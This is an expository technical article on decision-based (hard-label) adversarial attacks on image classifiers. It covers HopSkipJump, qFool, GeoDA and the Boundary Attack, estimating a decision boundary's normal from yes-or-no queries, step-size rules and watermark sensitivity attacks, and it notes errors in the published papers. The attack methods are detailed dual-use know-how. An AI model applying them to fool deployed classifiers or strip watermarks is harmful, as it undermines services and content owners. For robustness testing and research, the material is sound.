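# HopSkipJump and geometric hard-label attacks: estimating the direction of a decision boundary from labels alone

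## Attacking an image classifier that returns only a label

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. With images, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that may correctly label a picture "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after small changes to the pixel values. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks for more than a decade but have not removed it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge neural networks far less robust than human vision.

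HopSkipJump, qFool, GeoDA and SurFree are algorithms for finding adversarial examples when the classifier returns only the name of the top class. Each image the attacker submits counts as one query. Geometry makes the task feasible because a decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, lies somewhere between an image with the right label and one with a wrong label. An attacker who finds that surface and works out which way it faces knows roughly where to look for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel the image.

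### Three levels of access

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels changes the output fastest. With score access, the attacker sees only the probability of each class. A tiny change to the image shifts these probabilities slightly, and the attacker can estimate the gradient from many such shifts. With hard-label access, also called decision-based access, the attacker sees only the top class, and almost every tiny change leaves it the same. An attacker can also train or borrow a substitute model, attack it with full access, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target.

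Researchers disagree somewhat about how often real systems return only a label. Brendel and colleagues held that deployed systems rarely expose scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, counted label-only access among three settings that describe real classifiers better than full score access does. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, consider it most likely that a service returns scores for only the top few classes. Their example of a true label-only system is a face-recognition tool that reports a match or a mismatch.

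In the survey, Suya and colleagues also adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where only the top score is visible, and ran it with up to 100,000 queries per image. SignFlip, an existing hard-label attack that ignores the score, mostly did better. The researchers took this as a sign that attacks on partial scores are immature. The result also suggests that hiding scores protects a service less than its operators might expect.

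Brendel and colleagues tried their own attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. Clarifai returns scores, but they passed only the top name to the attack. They obtained adversarial images for both models. Most needed much larger changes than the attack needed on networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and some showed slightly noticeable noise.

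Hard-label attacks are also useful for testing defences. A defence can make the gradient useless to a white-box attacker while leaving every adversarial example in place, a failure known as gradient masking. A well-known example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. At test time the second network's probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, so the gradient vanishes. This cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate returned to almost 100% once attackers used the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed. An attack that uses only labels does not need the gradient. When Brendel and colleagues ran such an attack on handwritten digits, the median squared perturbation was 0.0036 without distillation and 0.0042 with it. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, distillation roughly doubled the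 perturbation, but it stayed tiny. A simple gradient attack failed outright on the distilled networks for both datasets.

Gradient masking is still one of the most common reasons a broken defence looks sound, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). To detect masking, the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes at least one hard-label attack, and lists any gradient-free attack that beats the white-box ones as strong evidence of masking. However, according to the same guide, models with built-in randomness defeated the gradient-free attacks of the time, so a failed hard-label attack does not prove a model robust.

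### The problem and its units

Let x be the original image, written as a list of d pixel values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. The attacker looks for the image x′ that solves

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to φ(x′) = 1,

where φ(x′) is 1 if x′ counts as a success and −1 if it does not. In an untargeted attack any label other than that of x is a success. In a targeted attack only one chosen label is. Behind φ lies a continuous quantity, which Chen and colleagues call S: for an untargeted attack, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. A white-box attacker can compute S and its gradient. A hard-label attacker learns only its sign, one bit per query.

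Experimenters often instead fix a maximum distance and a query budget (the total number of queries allowed), then measure the share of images for which the attack succeeds within both limits. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) state the problem this way in *GuidedRay*, which presents a targeted attack.

Most papers measure the size of a change to an image by its L2 or L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity norm of 8/255, about 0.031, means that no value changes by more than 8 levels. This is the customary limit on CIFAR-10.

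Dividing an L2 size by √d gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, and multiplying that by 255 converts it to levels. For the 224 by 224 image, √d is about 388, so an L2 size of 10 corresponds to 6.6 levels per value and a size of 1 to about two thirds of a level. The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Turning one pixel value from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1, the same as changing every value by about two thirds of a level, but its L-infinity size is also 1, the largest possible. Moving all 150,528 values by 8 levels has a much larger L2 size, about 12, but a much smaller L-infinity size.

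### The decision boundary and its normal

If an image had only two pixel values, every image would be a point on a plane. The decision boundary would be a curve separating the images that the classifier gives the original label, including x, from those for which the attack succeeds. A short stretch of the curve around a point b looks straight, and the normal at b is the arrow perpendicular to that stretch, pointing to the side where the attack succeeds. Real images have d values, so the boundary is a surface instead of a curve, but it still has a single normal at each point where it is smooth. Papers often call the normal "the gradient" because it has the same direction as the gradient of S at b.

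The normal matters because it gives the direction of the smallest change. Take the simplest case, the flat-boundary model, in which the boundary near the image is a plane, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Write n for the normal, scaled to length 1, and h for the distance from x to the plane. A change r carries x onto the plane exactly when its component along n equals h:

n · r = h.

The left side equals the length of r times the cosine of the angle between r and n, so the length of r is h divided by that cosine. It is smallest when the cosine is 1, which means that r points along the normal and r = h n. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this fact in a white-box attack that, at each step, replaces the curved boundary with a flat one and projects onto it.

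Suppose the boundary is at distance h = 1 from x, and the attacker holds a boundary point b at distance D = 10. The cosine of the angle between the line from x to b and the normal n is h/D = 0.1, so the angle is about 84 degrees, and the line runs almost parallel to the boundary. If the attacker knew n, it could compute h = n · (b − x), and a point just past x + h n would be adversarial at about a tenth of the distance. Under the flat-boundary model, the attacker therefore only needs to learn n.

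The normal n also determines the best change for the L-infinity norm, but that change is different. If no pixel value may move by more than s, the component of the change along n is at most s times the sum of the absolute entries of n. The attacker reaches this maximum by raising each value by s where the entry of n is positive and lowering it by s where the entry is negative. The smallest L-infinity size is therefore h divided by that sum. If all entries of n had the same magnitude, the sum would be √d and the example above would need a change of 1/388, about two thirds of a level. The change would have to be larger if the normal were concentrated on fewer pixels.

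Real boundaries are curved. The smallest L2 change to x still meets the boundary at right angles, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains, but a point that satisfies this condition may be the closest to x only among neighbouring boundary points. Brendel and colleagues ran their attack ten times on one image, and the runs ended in essentially two different places, at similar distances from the image.

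### Finding a first boundary point

Score-based attacks start from x and move outwards. Hard-label attacks start inside the adversarial region and work back towards x, because near x every query returns the same label and doesn't indicate which way to move. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses this contrast to organise its comparison of the two types.

For an untargeted attack, random noise is enough to find a starting image. Chen and colleagues blend x with uniform random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. The starting image can be far from x. An image of pure noise is at an L2 distance of at least about 112 from a typical 224 by 224 original, since each pixel value contributes at least 1/12 on average to the squared distance.

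A classifier rarely assigns noise to the class an attacker wants, so a targeted attack starts from a real image of that class. Yuan and colleagues tested how much such an image helps when the attacker must change every pixel value by the same amount and can choose only whether each goes up or down. They copied the pattern of ups and downs from another image and followed it outwards from x. On ImageNet, patterns from images outside the target class reached that class 0.5% of the time, and patterns from images inside it 10% of the time. An attack that can move along the straight line to the target-class image always reaches the target class, because the line ends there. The choice of image still matters, and Chen and colleagues suspect that an arbitrary one can trap the search in a poor local minimum.

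The attacker then uses binary search to find the boundary between the original image x and the starting image x̃. The search runs over the points x + α(x̃ − x), where α = 0 gives x and α = 1 gives x̃. The attacker queries the midpoint of the interval. If it is adversarial, it replaces the end nearer x̃; otherwise, it replaces the end nearer x. Each query halves the interval, and the attacker keeps the end nearer x̃, which is adversarial and lies just past the boundary. For the L-infinity norm, the search is the same, except that the attacker clips every pixel value of x̃ to within a shrinking distance of its value in x instead of blending the images.

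Narrowing the interval to a fraction θ of its original length takes log₂(1/θ) queries, so ten queries locate the crossing to about one part in a thousand. Chen and colleagues set θ much smaller, to d^(−3/2) for L2 and d^(−2) for L-infinity, because HopSkipJump next makes very small random displacements around b, and the error in the position of b must be smaller still. For d = 150,528, this takes 26 and 35 queries. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of d, so doubling d adds one and a half queries to the L2 search on average. Binary search therefore uses few of an attack's queries, but it finds only where that one line crosses the boundary, and the crossing can be many times farther from x than the nearest boundary point.

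### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues (2018) was the first method to get from such a point to a small perturbation on ImageNet networks using labels alone. It is a random walk in which the attacker takes a random sideways step from the current adversarial image, keeping the distance to x constant, and queries the result. If the image is still adversarial, the attacker takes a short step towards x and queries again. The attacker undoes any step that leaves the adversarial region and draws another. The attacker also adjusts the length of the sideways step so that about half of these steps stay adversarial, the proportion expected where the boundary looks flat at that scale.

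The walk ends with small perturbations. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, its median squared perturbation fell between those of two white-box attacks, DeepFool and the method of Carlini and Wagner. It took about 1.2 million queries per image, whereas DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's image service, and at that rate one image would take about eleven hours. Brendel and colleagues point out that far fewer queries are enough to find a change that people cannot see, but the walk is slow at every stage.

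Much of the Boundary Attack's slowness comes from discarding information. When a sideways step fails, the attack uses the failure only to adjust the step length. But if the boundary is flat, a failed step from b has a component against the normal n, so the opposite step would have succeeded. Every label, whether the step succeeds or fails, gives a little information about the direction of n, and the attack never combines this information across steps.

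HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses that discarded information by averaging many such answers to estimate the boundary's normal. qFool and GeoDA also estimate the normal. According to the dates in *Back in Black* (2021), by Mahmood and colleagues, qFool came out in March 2019, eight days before HopSkipJump. GeoDA followed a year later. A second family, which includes SurFree and Triangle Attack, doesn't estimate the normal and uses its queries to test candidate images chosen from the boundary's geometry.

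## Estimating the boundary's direction from yes-or-no answers

HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA estimate the normal in essentially the same way. The attacker holds a boundary point b and draws N random directions u₁, …, u_N. For each direction the attacker queries the image b + δuᵢ, where δ is the probe radius, and records the answer φᵢ, which is +1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it is not. The estimate is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its answer,

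v = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_N u_N) / N,

scaled to length 1. Multiplying by −1 turns a failed probe around, so that on a flat boundary it too points to the adversarial side.

The three attacks draw their probes slightly differently. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump draws them uniformly from a sphere. qFool, introduced in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019), uses random vectors of equal length. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) draws every entry from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so the lengths vary. For a 224 by 224 image they vary by only about 0.2%, so the difference hardly matters.

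No probe depends on the answer to another, so the attacker can send all N at once. Liu and colleagues count this as a practical advantage over the Boundary Attack, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Four probes by hand

Suppose that an image has two pixel values, and that the boundary through b is a horizontal line with the adversarial region above it. The normal is (0, 1), but the attacker does not know this. The attacker draws four directions of length 1:

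(0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.28, 0.96), (−0.96, −0.28).

The first and third lead upwards and return +1. The second and fourth lead downwards and return −1, so they are reversed before being added, becoming (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28). The four vectors add up to (0.48, 2.64). Dividing by four gives (0.12, 0.66), and scaling to length 1 gives about (0.18, 0.98). The alignment, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true normal, is 0.98, so the estimate is about 10 degrees off.

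The vertical entries in the sum are all positive, so they add up, while the horizontal ones (0.6, −0.8, −0.28 and 0.96) largely cancel. The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Any probe u has a component n · u along the normal and a remainder t along the boundary. If the boundary is flat and passes through b, the answer is the sign of n · u. The mirror-image probe, with the same n · u but with −t, is equally likely and returns the same answer, so the remainders cancel over many probes. The component along n is multiplied by its own sign, so its contribution is always positive. The expected value of v is therefore a positive multiple of n.

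### How many probes a useful estimate takes

Four probes are plenty in two dimensions, but in the space of images a random probe runs almost entirely along the boundary. For d = 150,528, only about 0.2% of its length lies along the normal on average, and it takes many probes for the components along the boundary to cancel.

For Gaussian probes, a short calculation gives the alignment. Assume that the boundary is flat and passes exactly through b, that every entry of a probe has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the first coordinate axis points along n. The first entry of v is then the average of N absolute values of standard normal numbers, which is close to √(2/π), or 0.80. In each of the other d − 1 entries, the answers flip the signs of standard normal numbers without regard to their values. This leaves their distribution unchanged, so each entry of the average has mean 0 and variance 1/N,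 and together these entries add about (d − 1)/N to the squared length of v. Dividing the first entry by the length of v gives

alignment ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2N)).

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives a more general version of this formula that also covers noisy labels and base points off the boundary. It compares the formula with simulations for N and d between 10 and 10,000. The values below come from the formula, not from measurements on a network.

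| Probes | Alignment, 32 by 32 colour image (d = 3,072) | Alignment, 224 by 224 colour image (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 20,000 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

As long as N is much smaller than d, the alignment grows with the square root of N, so doubling the alignment takes four times as many probes. Getting the estimate to within 45 degrees of the true direction takes about 1.57d probes, or 236,000 for the larger image. Attackers can lower d by confining the probes to a subspace, such as the image's low frequencies.

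The running example is again the flat boundary with h = 1 and D = 10, now for a 224 by 224 colour image. About 1,000 probes give an estimate with alignment 0.065, or 86 degrees from the true normal. This is slightly worse than the direction from x to b, whose alignment is 0.1.

Even so, the estimate gives the attacker new information. A step of length 1 from b along the estimate moves 0.065 into the adversarial region. A step of the same length in a random direction moves only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary, and goes the wrong way half the time.

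### GeoDA's truncated Gaussian

Rahmati and colleagues arrive at the estimator by a different route. Once the attacker has reversed the failed probes, all N of them lie on the adversarial side of the flat boundary. They are then samples from a truncated Gaussian, a Gaussian distribution restricted to one side of a hyperplane. Lemma 1 of the paper gives its mean. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original probes, which records how much their entries vary and vary together, the mean is

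μ = c₁ Σ n.

The constant c₁ is the Gaussian density at zero divided by the probability of the remaining half. For probes of variance 1, this is 0.399/0.5 ≈ 0.80, the same √(2/π) as before.

If the probes vary equally in all directions, μ points along the normal. Otherwise, it tilts towards the directions in which they vary most, and an attacker who knows the probes' covariance Σ can correct for the tilt if Σ is invertible. Unequal variances let the attacker favour directions that seem promising in advance, such as a substitute model's normal at the same image.

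Lemma 2 limits the error for any finite number of probes. With probability at least 1 − p, the average v before scaling satisfies

‖v − μ‖ ≤ √(Tr(R)/N) + √(2λ log(1/p)/N).

Here R is the covariance matrix of the truncated Gaussian, Tr(R) is the sum of its diagonal entries and λ is its largest eigenvalue. For probes of variance 1, Tr(R) is d − 2/π and λ is 1, so the first term dominates and the limit is close to √(d/N).

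At the budgets that attackers use, this limit is too loose to guarantee a direction. With 1,000 probes and p = 0.05, the limit in the running example is about 12.3, while the length of μ is 0.80. An error fifteen times as long as μ could point the estimate in any direction. The limit falls below the length of μ only at about 239,000 probes.

The alignment formula is more informative than the lemma because it accounts for the direction of the error. Nearly all of the error runs along the boundary, so it reduces the estimate's alignment with n but cannot make the estimate point to the wrong side. On a flat boundary through b, the component of v along n is an average of positive numbers, so even a single probe gives an estimate on the correct side. The lemma's dependence on 1/√N is still useful, and Rahmati and colleagues use it to work out how to divide a query budget among the rounds of their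 attack.

### Bias from a curved boundary

The alignment formula describes only the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of probes grows. Chen and colleagues also analyse two errors that more probes do not remove. One arises because real boundaries curve, and the other because binary search never places b exactly on the boundary.

On a curved boundary, a probe that leaves b almost parallel to the surface can end up on the other side from where a flat boundary would put it. Theorem 2 of the HopSkipJump paper limits the resulting bias. It concerns S, the score difference whose sign gives the answer, and assumes that near b the gradient ∇S changes by at most L per unit of distance. The expected value of v, which is what an unlimited number of probes would give, then has an alignment of at least

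1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(b)‖²).

As the probe radius δ shrinks to zero, this approaches 1.

The proof compares the curved boundary with a flat one. The value of S at the probe b + δu is δ∇S(b) · u plus a curvature correction of at most ½Lδ² in absolute value. When |∇S(b) · u| > ½Lδ, the correction cannot change the sign, so the probe gets the same answer as with a flat boundary. These directions form two caps on the sphere of all directions, one around n and one around −n. By symmetry, the caps contribute only a multiple of n to the average.

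A thin band around the equator, which Chen and colleagues call the annulus, separates the two caps, and any answer for a direction in this band may be wrong. The proof shows that even the worst possible answers there shift the average by at most three times the probability that a random direction falls in the band.

The size of this shift matters relative to the component of the average along n, which is only about 0.8/√d for probes of length 1. In high dimensions, random directions also concentrate near the equator, so the probability that a probe falls in a band of fixed width there grows with √d. The ratio of the shift to the component therefore grows in proportion to δd, and the theorem contains its square.

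To keep the bias from growing with image size, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d, and HopSkipJump sets δ = D/d. The ratio R = ‖∇S(b)‖/L is a lower bound on the boundary's radius of curvature at b. With this δ, the guaranteed alignment is 1 − (9/8)(D/R)². This is positive only if R is larger than about 1.06D, so the theorem guarantees nothing for boundaries that may curve more tightly than that.

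The worst case is probably far from typical, since it requires all the answers in the band to bias the estimate in the same direction. On a spherical boundary, for example, the mirror-image argument still holds, so there is no bias.

### A base point slightly off the boundary

The probe length δ must be larger than in ordinary numerical differentiation, where the best displacement is about as small as rounding errors allow. Binary search leaves b a small distance g inside the adversarial region, and a probe returns −1 only if it moves b back across this gap. A probe typically moves b only δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If δ is too small, every probe returns +1 and v is an average of random vectors with no information about the normal.

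The loss depends on the ratio c = g√d/δ, the gap measured in typical probe movements. Chen and colleagues show that the chance of getting back across the boundary is at most (2/c) exp(−c²/2). The appendix of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues implies that, for Gaussian probes, the component of v along the normal shrinks by the factor exp(−c²/2). (The formula in their main text has a product where the appendix implies a ratio.) To make up for this, the attacker needs exp(c²) times as many probes, which is 2.7 times as many for c = 1, 55 for c = 2 and more than 8,000 for c = 3.

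HopSkipJump's fine binary-search tolerance, D/d^(3/2), keeps this loss small. Here D is, strictly, the distance from x to the adversarial image at which the search began. With δ = D/d, the tolerance equals δ/√d, so c is at most 1.

In the running example, the probe radius is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the tolerance is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The tolerance applies along the line from x to b, which runs almost parallel to the boundary, so the perpendicular gap is ten times smaller than the tolerance. This makes c at most 0.1, so the loss is negligible. Probes this short work only if the classifier accepts pixel values much finer than 8-bit image files can store.

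### Subtracting the mean answer

If most probes return the same answer, the attacker can reduce the sampling error by subtracting a baseline, the mean answer m, from each one:

v = [(φ₁ − m)u₁ + … + (φ_N − m)u_N] / (N − 1).

Subtracting the mean answer from each answer leaves the expected value unchanged, because the random directions average to zero. If 90 of 100 probes return +1 and 10 return −1, the mean answer is 0.8, so the 90 common answers get a weight of 0.2 each and the 10 rare ones a weight of −1.8. Each rare answer now counts nine times as much as a common one, which makes sense because only those probes crossed the boundary. The noise along the boundary depends on the sum of the squared weights, which falls from 100 to 36.

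With many probes, subtracting the mean multiplies the variance by about 1 − m². Theorem 3 of the HopSkipJump paper formalizes this result, showing that subtracting the mean lowers the variance once the expected answer differs from zero by more than an amount of order 1/√N. The printed theorem mistakenly uses the square of the expected answer, which would give a negative variance for the 90-to-10 split. Its proof uses the squared difference between the share of +1 answers and one half, which is four times smaller. The version in the proof agrees with the factor 1 − m².

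Subtracting the mean answer, m, as a baseline only partly compensates for a base point that is off the boundary. With Gaussian probes and a flat boundary, a 90-to-10 split means that c is about 1.28. Without the baseline, the attacker would then need 5.2 times as many probes as at the boundary. Subtracting m lowers this to 1.9 times. When the answers split evenly, m is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

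### Choosing the probe radius

Probes should be short when the boundary is curved, but long when the base point is not exactly on the boundary. Chen and colleagues tested their compromise between the two on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet. They ran HopSkipJump on randomly chosen images and, at every tenth round from the 10th to the 60th, measured how well the estimate aligned with the network's true gradient. They tried five probe radii, from a hundredth of their proposed value to a hundred times it, each with and without the baseline.

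The proposed radius gave the highest alignment on average. The baseline improved the estimate further, especially at poorly chosen radii, where the answers were split very unevenly between yes and no. However, the "proposed" radius tested here includes a factor of 10 that is missing from the description of the algorithm. With the usual binary-search tolerance, the radius that did best was therefore 10D/d, not the D/d that the paper recommends elsewhere.

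Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the radius matters much less if the binary search's tolerance scales with it. They ran HopSkipJump with radii from D/d to D, setting the tolerance to δ/√d each time, and the quality of the adversarial images stayed largely the same. This suggests that the ratio of radius to tolerance matters more than the radius itself, and that the curvature bias in Theorem 2 is small in practice, at least on the small images they tested.

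Their own attack on noisy classifiers, where longer probes give clearer answers, uses δ = √d · D/100. On CIFAR-10 this is 0.55D, about 1,700 times HopSkipJump's radius. The rule cannot be used unchanged on large images, because for a 224 by 224 image it would make the probes almost four times as long as D.

qFool sets the radius by feedback. If b lies on the boundary and the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the probes, about half of the probes should be adversarial. After each round, Liu and colleagues take the difference between one half and the adversarial share and change the radius by that proportion, with a rule that decides between lengthening and shortening. A share of 80% changes the radius by 30%, and a share of 52% changes it by 2%.

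GeoDA also aims for an even split, by tuning the variance of its Gaussian probes. Rahmati and colleagues sent 1,000 queries around one boundary point, b, to see how the variance affects the split. Every probe was adversarial when the variance was too small, because b lay slightly on the adversarial side, and also when it was too large, because the noise destroyed the original label. The classifier returned both answers only at intermediate variances.

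An excess of adversarial answers can therefore mean that the probes are too short or too long, and the attacker cannot tell which from the split alone. An even split does not prove that the radius is good either, because a boundary that bends towards x in some directions and away from it in others can divide the probes evenly even when it is far from flat. HopSkipJump's fixed rule avoids these ambiguities, but it requires the binary search to be as precise as the analysis assumes.

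### Watermark attacks and one-bit compressed sensing

Attackers were estimating the boundaries of watermark detectors from yes-or-no answers well before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. A digital watermark is a secret, invisible mark in an image, and a watermark detector is a classifier with two classes, marked and unmarked. An attacker who sees only the detector's answers may want to remove the mark while changing the image as little as possible. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) point out in *SurFree* that this is the same problem as finding an adversarial example from labels alone.

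A line of watermarking research that began in 1997 developed all the main techniques of current attacks: using binary search to reach the boundary, estimating the gradient at a "sensitive" point on it, and working in fewer dimensions. Researchers called these methods sensitivity attacks because they exploit how a detector near its threshold reacts to slight changes in the image.

The argument that random errors cancel in an average also appears there. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) used the law of large numbers to prove that an earlier attack by Kalker and colleagues converges. Kalker's family of attacks relies on unlimited access to the detector, and the 2005 paper offered a non-iterative alternative.

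*The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) then removed the need to know how the detector works by using only its binary output. The paper presents the attack as suitable for most known watermarking methods, both for removing marks and for forging them. Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJump "very similar" to it. The HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA papers cite none of this work, so they may well describe independent rediscoveries of the method.

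Researchers also tried sensitivity attacks in a public contest, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), which ran from December 2005 to June 2006. Entrants had to remove the watermark from three 512-by-512-pixel images with as little distortion as possible. In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) describe their results with sensitivity attacks and with guessing the secret key. In the last work in this line that Maho and colleagues discuss, John Earl (2007) stopped estimating the gradient and instead tried random directions, as SurFree later did.

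The problem is also closely related to one-bit compressed sensing, a signal-processing method that recovers an unknown vector from the signs of its dot products with known random vectors. If the boundary is flat, each answer φᵢ is the sign of n · uᵢ. These signs don't determine the length of n, but the attacker needs only its direction.

Among all vectors w of length 1, the scaled average maximises the sum of the terms φᵢ(uᵢ · w), so it is the direction that agrees best with the answers as a whole. Yaniv Plan and Roman Vershynin showed in 2012 that maximising the same sum over a smaller set of candidates can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. If the unknown vector has only s non-zero entries, on the order of s log(d/s) measurements are enough, even when d is far larger. HopSkipJump assumes no such structure in the normal, and the number of probes it needs for a given alignment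 grows in proportion to d.

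## How HopSkipJump moves along the boundary

To get closer to the original image x, HopSkipJump moves in two stages. The attacker first steps from the boundary point b along the estimated normal, which points deeper into the adversarial region. The attacker then moves straight toward x until reaching the boundary again, usually at a point closer to x than b was.

### One iteration

At the start of iteration t the attacker holds an adversarial image x̃. In the first iteration this is the starting image, and later it is the result of the previous iteration. In the L2 version, the attacker then does the following:

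1. Run a binary search on the line between x̃ and x. The adversarial end of the last interval becomes b, and D is its distance from x.
2. Send 100√t probes around b and compute the estimate v, with the mean answer subtracted and the length scaled to 1.
3. Try the point b + ξv, where ξ = D/√t. If it is not adversarial, halve ξ and try again until it is. The successful point becomes the next x̃.

After the last iteration, one more binary search brings x̃ back to the boundary, and that point is the attack's output.

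In the binary search, α is again the weight on the adversarial image x̃, so α = 0 gives x. Chen and colleagues use this convention in Algorithm 1, which describes the search, but in equation 6 they multiply x by α instead. A programmer who combined the two would swap the ends of the search.

### Why a poor estimate still helps

In the running example, with h = 1 and D = 10, HopSkipJump sends 1,000 probes in iteration 100, which gives an alignment of about 0.065. The first step length it tries is 10/√100 = 1. The figures below come from the flat-boundary model, not from measurements in the paper.

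Height here means distance from x along the normal. The boundary is at height 1, and b lies on it, about 9.95 to the side. A step of length 1 along the estimate raises the height by 0.065, to 1.065. The rest of the step runs along the boundary in an essentially random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the line from x to b, so by Pythagoras's theorem the step increases the distance from x only slightly, from 10 to about 10.06.

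On the straight line back to x, height and distance shrink in the same proportion. The line meets the boundary where the height is 1 again, so the new distance is 10.06/1.065, or about 9.4. In general, writing a for the alignment,

new D = h √(D² + ξ² + 2aξh) / (h + aξ).

If the estimated normal were perfect (a = 1), the same step would double the height and reduce D to about 5.1. An estimate that is 86 degrees off still shortens the distance by 5.6%, because the height increases in proportion to the step's small component along the normal, while the much larger sideways component hardly lengthens the line.

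A purely random step would not work in this example, because the distance falls only if the alignment exceeds about 0.005, and a random direction typically has an alignment of 0.002.

### Choosing the length of the step

The halving in step 3, which Chen and colleagues call geometric progression, ensures that the next binary search starts with one point on each side of the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the halving always ends, because b itself is adversarial and a short enough step from b in any direction stays on the adversarial side.

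If the boundary is flat and the estimate points to the correct side, the first step tried succeeds at any length. A curved boundary can severely limit the step length. Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius R with b on its surface. A step with alignment a stays inside the ball only if it is shorter than 2aR. With an alignment of 0.065, the limit is 0.13R, so a step of length 1 needs a radius of at least 7.7. A poor estimate therefore does more harm in a small adversarial region, where the attacker can take only short steps.

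If the estimate points to the wrong side, the attacker keeps halving the step until it is too short to cross the tiny gap between b and the boundary. In the running example, with an alignment of −0.065, this takes about 22 halvings. By then the attacker has used all of the iteration's queries and barely moved.

The initial length D/√t is a compromise. It is too short in the running example, where the best length under the flat-boundary model is about 6.5, which would bring D down to 8.4. Later in an attack, D/√t can be too long. If D is already down to 1.1 and the alignment is still 0.065, the best step is only about 0.014, and a step of D/10 = 0.11 would slightly increase the distance. Near the closest boundary point, D can fall only a little further, so the sideways error matters more and the steps must shrink faster than D does.

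The first iteration is also risky, because the step is as long as D and 100 probes give an alignment of only about 0.02. On a flat boundary, this step shortens the distance only if D is more than about 20 times h. In the running example, it would increase D from 10 to 11.7, and HopSkipJump would accept the worse point because it checks only that the new image is adversarial. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet usually start far enough away to avoid this problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the slower Boundary Attack was still at a median distance of 37 after 1,000 queries, while HopSkipJump eventually reached 0.84.

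Chen and colleagues compared seven rules for the initial step length on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, and kept the halving in every case:

| Rule for the initial step length | Result |
|---|---|
| D/√t | Best performance |
| D/t | Slightly slower |
| D, with no decay | Slightly slower |
| Grid search over many lengths | Extra queries at first, then a comparable rate of progress |
| Constant 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | Poor performance |

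The grid search needed extra queries because it returned to the boundary from each candidate point and kept the length that gave the smallest distance. The constant-step rules perform poorly because D shrinks so much during an attack. On this network, HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.13 after 20,000, so a step of 0.1 would grow from about a fifth of D to three quarters of it.

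The small gap between the three rules that scale with D suggests that the scaling matters more than the exact rate of decay. But the comparison covers only one network with small images, where the same number of probes gives a much better estimate than on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues took the square-root rule from their convergence theorem, though the theorem covers only steps that shrink somewhat faster.

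### The L-infinity version

To minimise the largest change to any pixel value, the attacker changes both the step and the return. The step becomes b + ξ sign(v), which moves each pixel value by ξ, up or down according to the sign of v there. ξ again starts at D/√t, but D is now the L-infinity distance. Chen and colleagues use only the signs because this converged faster in practice.

Most of the estimate's individual signs are barely more reliable than guesses. If the entries of the normal and of the estimate's error are both roughly Gaussian, an alignment of 0.065 means about 52% of the signs are correct. In a 224 by 224 colour image, that still moves about 6,000 more pixel values the right way than the wrong way.

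To return to the boundary, the attacker clips x̃ to a box around x. For a weight α between 0 and 1, let c be α times the L-infinity distance between x̃ and x. The new value of pixel i is

min(max(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ − c), xᵢ + c).

The binary search looks for the smallest α at which the clipped image is still adversarial.

Suppose x has pixel values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and x̃ has (0.9, 0.45, 0.35). The L-infinity distance between them is 0.4, so α = 0.5 gives a box that extends 0.2 on either side of x in each pixel. Clipping x̃ to this box gives (0.7, 0.45, 0.35), which changes only the first pixel. The L2 version halves all three pixels' differences from x and gives (0.7, 0.475, 0.425).

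The clipping formula printed in the paper has the original and adversarial values in the wrong places. Taken literally, it would never make a pixel darker than it was in the original image.

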